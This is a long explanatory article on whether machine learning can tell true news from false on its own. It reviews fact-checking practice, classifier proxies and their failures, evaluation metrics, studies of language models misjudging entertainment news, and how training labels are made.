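# Can machine learning alone tell true online news from false, and what is human fact-checking still needed for?

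## What is being judged, and by whom

Automated misinformation detection uses software to decide whether a news story, a social media post or a single statement is true. Research on it grew quickly after the 2016 American presidential election. Critics have since argued that the systems are fragile, that they do harm when people trust them, and that they should assist professional fact-checkers instead of replacing them. The dispute is about whether machine learning can do this work alone and, if not, which parts still need a person.

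The case for automation starts from a shortage of fact-checkers. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university group that tracks them. That is more than double the total of about 180 in late 2016, but below the 2024 peak of 464. In the survey behind the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

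False claims can spread widely before fact-checkers respond. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, cite research showing that some viral claims get more than half their spread within ten minutes of being posted. Volunteers are also too slow. On X, users can write Community Notes on posts, and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for the raters' decision on it.

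### Claims, articles, accounts and outlets

Anyone who builds a detection system first has to decide what it will judge. The smallest unit is the claim, a single statement that someone can check. An article may contain dozens of claims, and most of them can be accurate even when the article as a whole is misleading. An account or outlet is a larger unit still, and a verdict on it is a prediction about everything it publishes.

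In *The science of fake news*, Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018) argued for judging outlets rather than individual stories, at least when the aim is to measure how common fake news is. They defined fake news as fabricated information that copies the form of news media but not their editorial process or intent. Because this definition depends on the publisher's practices, researchers can avoid the "morass" of ruling on every story. However, an outlet's rating cannot establish whether a particular story is true.

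"False" needs careful definition too. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a language model to score tweets and gave it six signs of a misleading post: a factual error, a doctored image or video, outdated information, missing context, an unverified claim presented as fact, and a joke that readers might take literally. Several of these can apply to a post in which every word is accurate. Whether satire misleads depends on the reader as much as the text. "One person's satire can be another person's fake news," Mevan Babakar of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact said in The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017).

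Some claims cannot yet be judged true or false, and for others the verdict can change. Nakov and colleagues point out that a statement about infection rates may be wrong today and right next week. If a government withholds its statistics, nobody outside it can settle a claim about them.

Professional fact-checkers therefore tend to give graded verdicts. The American site PolitiFact rates claims on a scale from True to Pants on Fire. It recently gave a Mostly True to Donald Trump's statement that the United States was producing more oil than Saudi Arabia and Russia combined, and a Mostly False to his statement that the typical 401(k) retirement account had gained almost $30,000 in 13 months (both listed beneath Jacobson's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, 2026).

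Researchers then merge such grades into fewer categories, but not always in the same way. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) sorted 23,786 PolitiFact ratings into accurate, misinformation and mixed, and put Mostly False in "mixed". *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which used 214,646 claims from fact-checkers around the world, counted Mostly False as false. The retirement-account claim would therefore be mixed in the first study and false in the second.

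### How a professional fact-check proceeds

To find claims to check, PolitiFact's journalists read transcripts, speeches, press releases and campaign brochures, scan television and social media, and take suggestions from readers, according to the organization's statement of method, *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*.

Fact-checkers cannot check every claim they find, so they use five questions to choose. Does the statement rest on a fact that someone could verify? Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? Is it significant, or just a slip of the tongue? Will other people repeat it? Would an ordinary person hear it and wonder whether it is true? In many organisations, the fact-checker then pitches the claim to editors with a plan for investigating it, as *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) describes.

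The way fact-checkers choose claims affects anything built on their verdicts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 118,112 claims that 39 fact-checking organisations had assessed in English, and found that only 8.0% had been rated true. The share was far higher, at 73.7%, for Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions that readers send in. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects which claims fact-checkers pick, and is not an estimate of how much of the news is false.

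To gather evidence, the fact-checkers interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) first look for an earlier check of the same claim, which may save them the whole job. If they find none, they search for sources, and for broader claims they talk to experts, often people they know from previous checks. PolitiFact's reporters also contact the speaker, who may have a source. Part of the work is figuring out what the claim means. Nakov and colleagues give the example "The COVID death rate is rising," which could refer to deaths among the whole population or among the infected, over a day or a month, in one town or the entire world, and the answers may differ.

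The fact-checker reaches a verdict only after this work, and some fact-checkers don't reduce it to a label. Full Fact told The Register in 2017 that it laid out the evidence on each side and left the conclusion to the public. A fact-checking organisation copy-edits the report, then publishes it with its sources. Member organisations sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which asks for enough detail "that readers can replicate our work", as reproduced in FactCheckNI's *Code of Principles*. If the claim was false, the fact-checkers may ask whoever made it for a correction. Signatories must also publish a policy for correcting their own mistakes and follow it "scrupulously", under the version of the code in Full Fact's *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*.

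### Training a classifier, and looking things up instead

A news classifier is a model that predicts a label from an item's text, source or pattern of spread, without consulting any evidence about what happened. To build one, researchers collect items already labelled, for example as "true" or "false", and convert each item into numbers, such as counts of its words or the age of the account that posted it. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. The researchers use these labels as ground truth, meaning that they treat them as correct even though some may be wrong.

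The computer scientist William Wang assembled LIAR, a widely known collection, from 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had rated over about a decade. Motherboard described it as ten times the size of any other fake news database created in response to the 2016 election.

Researchers test the model on labelled items kept out of training and count how often it is right. Articles about the same hoax must not appear in both the training and test sets, because the model could then score well by recognising that hoax. Even a clean test measures accuracy only on material resembling the test set. In use, the model is applied to new topics, writers and tricks, a mismatch called distribution shift. The model also relies on proxies, measurable features such as writing style that often accompany falsehood, so it can miss a lie written in a sober style.

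An evidence-based checker instead gathers documents about a claim and judges the claim against them. Nakov and colleagues use the example "In 2017, global electricity demand grew by 3%." The sentence would read the same if the true figure were 1%, so a classifier that reads only the wording has no basis for judging the claim. A checker with access to official statistics can look up the number.

Evidence-based checkers of the late 2010s worked in stages. For the FEVER task, a shared test built on Wikipedia, a typical program retrieved articles that matched the claim, picked out the most relevant sentences, and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Today the usual evidence-based checker is a language model with web search, which can write its own queries and read the results. Those results may well include a fact-check that a journalist has already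 published.

### Keeping score

Suppose a system judges 1,000 items, of which 100 are really false. The counts below are invented.

| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System says "false" | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| System says "true" | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, here 80 plus 860 out of 1,000, or 94%. That is only four percentage points better than a program that calls everything true, which would reach 90% and catch no false news.

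Precision is the share of flagged items that are really false, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. The other 40 are false positives, true items that the system has called false. Recall is the share of false items that get flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Flagging more items usually raises recall and lowers precision, and F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

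For the table this comes to about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The same calculation for the "true" label gives about 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.85, and it counts a rare label as heavily as a common one. The program that calls everything true would score only 0.47 on macro-F1. All these figures except recall also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are false, which is set high here, at one in ten.

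### The Fake News Challenge

In 2016, some people thought quick automated fact-checking was close. HeroX, a company that runs prize competitions, hosted a contest with a $50,000 purse for automated fact-checking, "whether instantaneous, or just faster than humans can check". Contestants had to judge fifty prepared claims. In January 2017, HeroX reported "shortfalls in technology" in the headline of its press release (HeroX, 2017).

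The Fake News Challenge, which ran from December 2016 to June 2017, had a longer influence. Dean Pomerleau, an entrepreneur and adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Delip Rao, the founder of an AI company, organised it. Pomerleau told The Register that he had "naively" expected the techniques behind spam filters to carry over easily. *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* (Fortis, 2017) instead describes him as a sceptic from the start who bet colleagues that it could not be done. After talking to journalists and machine-learning researchers, the pair concluded that fully automatic truth labelling was "virtually impossible" with the technology of the day.

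The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot* (2017) reprinted their reasons. There was little labelled data, almost all of it was under copyright, and it was too varied and unstructured to train on easily. People would also contest any set of truth labels as biased. The first three were practical obstacles of their time, and LIAR soon eased the first, but better technology does not remove the complaint about bias. Rao also objected that a machine would need a subtle understanding of the world. That objection is weaker now that language models can search for evidence and reason about it.

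So the organisers set an easier task, stance detection. Given a headline and the body of an article, a program had to classify the body as agreeing with the headline, disagreeing with it, discussing it without taking sides, or unrelated to it. A fact-checker could use the output to sort search results into reports for and against a claim. The organisers also imagined a cruder use, in which software could provisionally mark a claim false if several credible outlets disagreed with it, and leave a person to decide whether to look further.

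Fifty teams took part in the Fake News Challenge. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) later reran the three best systems in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* and found that the scoring had made them look better than they were. Of 75,385 headline-article pairs, 72.8% were unrelated, mostly because the organisers had matched headlines with articles at random. A program earned a quarter of a point for telling related pairs from unrelated ones, which was easy, and the remaining three quarters for naming the right kind of relation. A program that separated the pairs perfectly and then answered "discusses" for every related one would have scored 0.833, higher than the winner's 0.820.

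On macro-F1, a stricter measure, the three systems scored about 0.6, and the runner-up overtook the winner. On articles that disagreed with their headline, perhaps the most useful kind for a fact-checker, the winner's F1 was 0.035. Part of the reason was the features the programs used. Baird, Sibley and Pan, of the winning team, list the number of words shared by headline and body among theirs, but shared words are a poor guide to whether a writer is endorsing a story or mocking it.

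People found the task hard as well. Hanselowski and colleagues had five raters label 200 pairs. Without the unrelated pairs, agreement among the raters fell to 0.218, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their pooled answers reached a macro-F1 of 0.754 against the official labels.

### Three things "necessary" can mean

In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, 73% of organisations said AI would play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to lead. But the claim that humans are necessary can be about accuracy, dependence or accountability, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

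The claim that machine learning alone cannot tell true news from false can be about accuracy, meaning that machines make more mistakes than people do. Babakar had this in mind when telling The Register that a computer could check population numbers but not a claim like "the NHS is in crisis", which requires interpreting several sets of data. Any such claim about accuracy needs a date, because the next system may prove it wrong. Testing it requires people and machines to judge the same items, and the Fake News Challenge labels give reason not to assume that the people would score 100%.

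A machine depends on human fact-checkers if its materials come from their work. The LIAR dataset consists of PolitiFact's judgements. Squash, a system from the Duke Reporters' Lab that Nakov and colleagues describe, transcribed live speeches and matched the claims in them to fact-checks that people had already written, so it couldn't help with a claim nobody had checked. A machine could be more accurate than every individual fact-checker and still get worse if the reporting it draws on stopped.

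Accountability concerns who answers for a verdict. Publishing wrong fact-checks could badly damage an organisation's reputation, and Nakov and colleagues call this a major hurdle to fully automated verification, since no method will be perfect. Higher accuracy would make such damage rarer, but it would not settle who must explain and correct the errors. The need for someone answerable does not prove that a person must repeat every check. An editor could take responsibility for a machine's verdicts, as editors already do for articles they did not report. How much the editor must verify for that responsibility to mean anything is a practical question.

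## Style, source and spread as substitutes for truth

Critics of automated detection begin by pointing out that a news classifier can learn from anything in the input that helps predict the labels, including things that have no bearing on the facts. Suppose the word "shocking" appears more often in training articles labelled false than in those labelled true. A simple classifier will give the word a weight in favour of "false", add up the weights of all the words in a new article, and decide by the total. Neural networks combine features in more complicated ways and may pick up patterns no researcher thought of, but they too learn whatever separates articles labelled true from those labelled false.

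The word "shocking" is then a proxy for falsehood. It may work for years if false stories keep containing it and true stories don't. Once that association weakens, the classifier starts making mistakes that it cannot detect.

### The signals, and why they worked

Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, sorted research on misinformation detection by what each system judges: claims, articles, user accounts, networks of accounts, or websites. All the article-level systems they reviewed relied on proxies for truth, and word frequency, sentiment and genre were among the most common.

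Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, attribute most of these signals' early successes to people changing their language when they lie. But *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) points out that fact-checkers mostly write up false stories, so researchers often take the articles they label true from a few mainstream publishers. A model can then also score well by distinguishing one newsroom's habits from another's.

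Systems that judge accounts look at profile pictures, biographies, account age and commenting behaviour. They usually learn from published lists of known trolls, and they find similar accounts with more than 80% accuracy. Investigators compiled those lists by hand, sometimes using unpublished intelligence, so these systems depend on human work.

Systems that judge websites use domain names, security certificates, hosting and advertising. Many misinformation sites don't last. Chalkiadakis and colleagues found a median life of four years among 283 of them, according to Xiao and Mayer. A site's age and condition are therefore some evidence of whether it publishes misinformation, but a dataset can make that evidence look stronger than it is. In the training data that Hounsel and colleagues used, every real-news site was still running but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so a model could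 do well on that data by detecting which sites were offline.

Sharing patterns can work without any text at all. Agrawal, de Alfaro and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data*, collected 5.5 million articles that 9 million Twitter users had shared between August and December 2017. One of their algorithms starts from a published list of several hundred dubious sites. Articles from those sites get a score of −1, a random sample of other articles gets +1, and the rest start at 0. The program then scores each user by what that user has shared:

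user score = (G − B) / (G + B)

G is the sum of the positive scores among the user's articles, and B is the sum of the negative ones with the minus sign dropped. Both include a constant of 0.02, which prevents division by zero. The program then scores the unlabelled articles with the same formula, using the scores of the users who shared them. It repeats the cycle three times and flags every article with a final score below zero.

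A user who has shared three articles from listed sites and one from the sample of others has a G of 1.02 and a B of 3.02, which gives a score of about −0.5. If nobody else shares the next article this user posts, that article gets about −0.93 in the first round, and its text plays no part in the score. The method works to the extent that people who share articles from one dubious site also share articles from others. It agreed with the site lists on about 90% of articles.

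### What 248 studies tested

Security researchers call a critical review a "SoK", short for systematization of knowledge. Xiao and Mayer published the final version of theirs in August 2025. They started with 23 widely cited surveys of the field and followed up their references. They then searched Google Scholar for work on each kind of target and took the 50 most cited papers from each search, favouring those with many citations per year so that older work would not displace newer work. This left 219 relevant papers, to which they added 29 from four leading security conferences. The resulting 248 papers were published from 2009 to 2024, and Xiao and Mayer examined 87 of them in depth. The review covers only English text and contains little about systems built on large language models.

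Of the studies that reported performance, about 70% claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task, but Xiao and Mayer argue that these tasks often didn't closely match the problem that platforms face.

Social media companies need to judge posts about new events quickly, often before anyone has established the facts. Researchers usually cited this need as their motivation but did not test for it. About half of the claim-level papers used LIAR or other PolitiFact data, and papers that used LIAR came out on average two years after it did. In 42% of the article-level papers, the training and test articles covered the same topic, such as the 2016 election or the Boston Marathon bombing, but a platform has no labelled articles about a new story to train on. Systems that track how widely a story spreads face a different delay, since they can recognise a viral rumour only after many people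 have shared it.

Most article-level systems also used crude labels, giving a whole article a single verdict of true or false. No study in the collection was designed to detect insinuation or leading questions.

Fewer than 10% of the methods had been tried on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% in real time. The few real-time tests found "precipitous" drops in performance. Two of them involved website classifiers, and Xiao and Mayer suspect that these did worse because they were trained on news sites, while most websites don't carry news.

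The other 95% might work in live use, but without live tests, their published accuracy figures are weak evidence that they would. Outsiders would also struggle to find out, because Xiao and Mayer obtained both code and data in fewer than 30% of their attempts.

### Changing the facts and keeping the style

Xiao and Mayer ran their own tests on the systems they could obtain. The most telling test was of an article classifier that Nasir and colleagues published in 2021. This neural network has one part that picks out short patterns of words and another that reads them in sequence. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its near-perfect accuracy, getting 99.5% on ISOT, a collection of 45,000 news stories, half true and half false. All the true stories in ISOT came from the news agency Reuters.

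The network did much worse on the original paper's other dataset, 804 stories about the Syrian war. Xiao and Mayer measured its accuracy there at 52.1%, while a program that called every story true would have got about 53%.

In May 2023 they gathered new material, taking excerpts from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles on politics, economics, science and entertainment, and treated all of them as true. The classifier labelled 72.7% of the Reuters excerpts and 67.3% of the Times excerpts correctly. Accuracy had already fallen by more than 25 percentage points before any falsehoods were introduced.

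Next they made half of each outlet's articles false by swapping names, reversing verbs and altering statistics. The edited articles still read like Reuters or the Times. Accuracy on the half-edited sets was 50.7% for Reuters and 49.2% for the Times.

It is tempting to read 50% as random guessing, but a classifier can get 50% here while being perfectly consistent. Let *a* be the share of unedited articles that it accepts as true, and *b* the share of edited articles that it accepts. Half the articles are of each kind, so:

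accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

The result is exactly 50% whenever *a* equals *b*, whether the classifier accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. The measured accuracies imply that *a* and *b* differed by less than two percentage points for both outlets, so making an article false had almost no effect on its chance of passing. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, make the stronger claim that changing the content but not the style "induces no change" in the classification.

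They also conclude that the classifier treated the two outlets' house styles differently, but this is less certain. Its accuracy on unedited articles did not differ significantly between the outlets. The argument rests on separate error rates, which are hard to reconcile with the other results. According to those rates, the classifier rejected every unedited article in the half-edited Reuters set, although it had accepted nearly three quarters of the full hundred from which those articles came. The finding about edited facts doesn't depend on these error rates, but it comes from a single system and only 100 edited articles.

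Earlier research on stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, had reached a similar result in a different way. Researchers have long used stylometry to work out who wrote a text. In 1963, for example, Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to attribute disputed historical documents. Researchers later applied stylometry to lies, and then to text written by language models.

Schuster and colleagues asked whether a detector could find the false statements in machine-written news. They used the one that came with Grover, a language model built to write and recognise fake news articles. After some training on examples, it could tell human articles from those containing machine-written text with about 95% accuracy, even when the machine had added only a single sentence. But when a model had written both the true and the false additions, the detector told them apart only 71% of the time,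 partly because the false additions tended to be longer. On short additions, accuracy was 62%. When the researchers reversed two statements in a New York Times article by adding or removing a "not", it was 53%.

A person's wording may reveal that they are lying. A language model writes in much the same way whether a sentence is true or false, so stylometry can help identify who or what wrote a text without showing whether it is accurate. One volunteer who saw only the text of the machine-extended articles reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector. A second volunteer, who could look things up, reached 0.84. With one person in each condition, this is only an illustration, but the second volunteer's advantage came from access to evidence, which the detector did not have.

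Style is a weak test of truth because a writer chooses it separately from the facts. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by pairing emotional tone with one label in training and the other in testing. Five trained detectors that normally averaged 77% to 80% accuracy fell to between 9% and 19%. Scores that far below 50% mean that the detectors had learned to use tone, which led to wrong answers when the pairing was reversed. The link between tone and truth would rarely reverse so completely in real news, so these figures show what the detectors rely on but don't predict how often they would fail.

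### When the news moves on

Proxies can also fail through distribution shift, even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this effect using 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. They repeatedly trained a model without one type of article, then compared its performance on that type with its performance on familiar articles.

The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

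| Articles missing from training | Score on familiar articles | Score on the missing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Less common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Less prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

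Some of the evidence goes against the critics. A model trained without any articles about COVID-19 did no worse on pandemic news than on other news, apparently because established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about other things. Performance also declined less over time than the researchers expected. Models usually still worked on articles from years close to their training data, and performance fell dramatically only on articles from distant years.

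Changing the publishers reduced performance more. A model trained on centrist and left-leaning outlets was barely better than chance at telling reliable right-leaning outlets from unreliable ones. The "questionable" sources were also hard to classify. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that this is because such sites try to imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites tend to write about subjects of their own. Even on familiar articles, scores were only about 0.4 to 0.6, far below the near-perfect results on smaller datasets. The labels apply to outlets, not individual articles, so the experiment measures how well a model recognises a type of publisher.

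The standard for calling something misinformation sometimes changes. In *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, Yee (2025) argues that communities judge misinformation by their own informational preferences, which shift over time. An old label can then be wrong by today's standard even though the article is the same. Yee rejects larger fixed training sets as inadequate and prefers to keep sampling new data. That may well keep a classifier current, but somebody has to keep labelling the new examples.

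### Using proxies to choose what to check

Defenders of news classifiers can accept most of this and still find the classifiers useful. A proxy too weak to justify a verdict may be good enough for triage, where a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Xiao and Mayer themselves recommend research on systems that find urgent cases for human moderators to review.

In their Twitter study, Agrawal and colleagues used two lists of dubious sites that different people had compiled. Starting from one list, they treated a site as suspicious if their sharing algorithm flagged more than 5% of its articles. The algorithm found between 71% and 93% of the sites that appeared only on the other list, depending on which list it started from, so it could help someone keep a watch list up to date.

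At the same threshold, the Washington Post (5.6% of articles flagged), CBS News (9%), Fox News (41%) and the right-wing site Breitbart (85%) would all have been sent for investigation. These percentages mostly reflect how far each outlet's audience overlaps with the audiences of the listed sites, and are not estimates of how much of its news was false. The live version of the program flagged 32% of Fox News articles when it started from one list and 3% when it started from the other. An investigator can read the articles and discount such a figure, but a platform that automatically hid whatever the program flagged would treat Fox News very differently depending on which list it used.

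Network signals can also reveal coordination, such as many accounts posting the same thing at the same moment, which reading a single post would not show. Coordination can matter to a platform whether or not the posts are true. However, Xiao and Mayer note that coordinated activity need not be inauthentic, and inauthentic activity need not be malicious. For example, a charity's genuine supporters may all post on the same morning.

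Some systems also detect less than they seem to. TrollMagnifier, for example, looks for Reddit accounts that resemble known Russian trolls. It uses six counts of an account's interactions with those trolls and no information about timing. When Xiao and Mayer reran it, only one of the six, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave more than 60% accuracy by itself. Its developers say it can't find new kinds of trolling and needs a fresh list of known trolls for every task.

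### Language models and entertainment news

A stronger reply to the critics is that newer models have learned many facts. A language model trained on a wide range of text can reject "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", an example from Wan and colleagues, whatever style it is written in. The premise would then not apply to such models, at least for facts they have learned.

Results for small models did not support this. In the experiment on emotional tone, the switch hardly affected two language models that judged the articles without special training, but they had scored only 54% and 59% before it. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.25 on their articles, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.46.

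Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four much stronger models. Celebrity journalism can look disreputable and still be right, so it is a good test of whether a model judges the story or the genre. In 2009, for example, the gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. Lai took 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories from the same collection, GossipCop, and asked each model whether each one was real or fake. The models saw only the text and could not search the web. Since every story was real, every answer of "fake" was a false positive.

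| Model | Real entertainment stories called fake | Real hard-news stories called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Two of the models showed a clear bias against entertainment news and the other two showed no meaningful difference between genres, so this bias is not inevitable in language models.

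Writing style does not seem to explain the bias. Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as sober hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of them fake before the rewrite and five after, while GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter, so the test did not isolate style. Lai then read the reasons the two models gave for 85 of their mistakes. In 29 cases the model treated a claim about someone's private life as suspect because it was hard to verify, and in 21 it seemed to distrust entertainment journalism as such. If that reading is right, these models use the type of story as a proxy for truth, which is subtler than the proxies the old classifiers used.

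Changing the instructions helped only one model. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it corrected 77 of 155 false positives. In a small trial, GPT-5.2 corrected 3 of 33 and got 7 others wrong after previously getting them right. DeepSeek-V3.2 also changed its answer on 94 of the 249 entertainment stories it had called fake when Lai reran the original question.

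The low error rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are the best evidence here that a model can assess gossip without assuming it is false because of its genre. They don't show that either model can spot a false story, since this test contained none. Lai tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on false entertainment stories, and it caught 51% of them.

Memory may also have helped. GossipCop is an old collection, so a model may have seen its stories, or later coverage of them, in training. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *LiveFact* that models can score well on fixed datasets through this kind of recall. They instead built a test from new events each month, and the best of 22 language models scored 72.4% on it, even with evidence supplied. A model's knowledge also stops at a certain date, which for GPT-5.2 is August 2025. A model that cannot look up later events has to judge reports of them by how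 plausible they sound.

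## Who decides which news counts as false

A news classifier learns from labels that people assign. Critics argue that it can be no more authoritative than those labels, which are human judgements.

The people who label the training articles decide what counts as false, but a classifier can be more accurate than their labels if their mistakes are random. Suppose they label 1,000 articles and get 100 of them wrong at random. If some pattern of words reliably marks the false articles, about nine in ten of the articles with that pattern will still be labelled false. The classifier will learn to call all of them false, including the ones the labellers got wrong. But training preserves mistakes that the labellers share. If the 100 mistakes are all true celebrity stories that the labellers distrusted, the classifier will learn to treat celebrity stories as more likely to be false.

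Evidence-based checkers depend less on labels because they can classify a claim without having seen a labelled example like it. Researchers still need human-made labels to test how often these checkers are right.

### Turning fact-checks into labels

Fact-checking organisations publish many of their verdicts in ClaimReview, a data format that the Duke Reporters' Lab developed with Google and others. An entry records the claim, who made it, where it appeared, who checked it and the verdict, so software can collect results without interpreting the articles. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, the ClaimReview database holds more than 250,000 claims.

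Researchers often treat these verdicts as settled. For example, *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) calls PolitiFact's ratings "a reliable grounding" for testing automated systems. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 language models had to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim. Accuracy in such a test means agreement with one organisation, so a model that was right where PolitiFact was wrong would be marked wrong.

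True claims are scarce in fact-checks. For the *Pareto* paper, researchers wanted 200 claims at each of PolitiFact's six ratings, but found only 165 with the top rating in almost four years of fact-checks. Other organisations publish even fewer. *Fact-check?* looked at 26 that had each published at least 500 checks, and at the median organisation only 1.1% of verdicts were "true". These true claims are also unusual, because somebody doubted them enough to have them checked. A classifier trained on them learns little about ordinary accurate news.

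Turning the verdicts into labels involves more decisions, which technical papers rarely discuss. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes them. Social scientists met regularly for about eight months with data scientists who were building a misinformation dataset, and the two groups wrote the paper together. The dataset linked roughly 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations to more than 20 million tweets.

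Each organisation worded its verdicts differently, so the team trained a model to sort the verdicts into "factual", "misinformation" or "other". "Half true" counted as misinformation. The team dropped inconclusive verdicts, which were classed as "other", and kept only claims on which the fact-checkers agreed. About 95% of the remaining claims were misinformation.

Each of these decisions is defensible, but together they remove the claims that fact-checkers found difficult. A good score on the remaining claims is weak evidence of how a system would handle a disputed one. Because the labels were so unbalanced, the team reported F1 for each label instead of overall accuracy. It decided against balancing the dataset with articles from trusted outlets, because a model might then have learned to tell old material from new instead of true from false.

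Labels also go out of date. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. When calls to investigate grew in 2021, PolitiFact archived its original verdict and described the claim as "widely disputed". A classifier trained on the 2020 verdict would not have reflected this change. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues report that, during the same controversy, Facebook automatically labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

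Sometimes it is unclear whether a label applies to a report or to the claim it repeats. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025), in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, imagine a report that a celebrity said turmeric cures COVID-19. If the celebrity did say it, one labeller could mark the report true, while another could mark it false because turmeric doesn't cure COVID-19. A classifier trained on both labellers' work would be given contradictory labels for the same sentence.

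Researchers can at least state the conditions under which a label holds. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers. Each label applies at a stated date, and the evidence must come from a list of 1,397 approved web domains. Someone still had to choose those domains, which include the websites of companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, on the grounds that listing rules govern what companies say about their own products.

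A claim's label also depends on how annotators' opinions are combined. Three annotators judged each claim in the Japanese test as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Niwa and colleagues let "supported" and "refuted" override "not enough information", because annotators had to record a passage as evidence for either of those labels. One annotator who found a passage could therefore outweigh two who found none, whereas a simple majority vote would have labelled the claim "not enough information".

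### Rating the outlet

Careful labelling is expensive. The Japanese claims cost about $7.50 each to label, so checking just one claim in each of 381,000 articles would cost nearly $2.9 million at that rate. It is much cheaper to rate a few hundred outlets and give every article its publisher's rating.

Horne, Nevo and Smith (2023), in *Ethical and safety considerations in automated fake news detection*, tested that shortcut by training three models on 381,000 articles with outlet-level labels, then running them on more than 140,000 later articles. In validation, the models scored 90%, 76% and 73% at predicting the rating of each article's publisher. On the later articles, their classifications conflicted with each other and showed a political skew.

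A model trained on outlet ratings can become politically skewed in two ways. The people rating the outlets may hold one side to a stricter standard, which skews the labels. Even if the ratings are fair, when more of one side's outlets are unreliable, the model may learn to treat that side's vocabulary as a sign of falsehood and label accurate articles from its better outlets as false. Correcting the ratings would fix only the first problem, because the second comes from giving every article the same label as its publisher.

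Outsiders may also find the ratings hard to inspect. Aïmeur and colleagues note that researchers defer to rating organisations to keep their own biases out of the labels, but those organisations may have their own biases and undisclosed methods. Some are for-profit businesses. They also argue that an AI system can only be "a mirror" of its training data. This describes a classifier trained on outlet ratings fairly well, but it fits an evidence-based checker less well, because a document the checker retrieves can contradict what it learned in training.

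### Labels from a crowd

Community Notes is a third source of labels, and it doesn't depend on a professional organisation. Anyone who writes a note classifies the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X's rules don't allow it to display "not misleading" notes, however high their ratings.

*Fact-check?* measured what this leaves out, using 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, the AI assistant built into X, to verify in early 2026. Of the notes contributors had written on these posts, 2,981 (27.3%) defended the post. Raters judged these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, against 50.0% for notes that criticised a post, but X displayed none of the defending notes. A dataset built from displayed notes therefore has no "true" labels. Treating posts without notes as true would not help, because 84.4% of the posts had no note.

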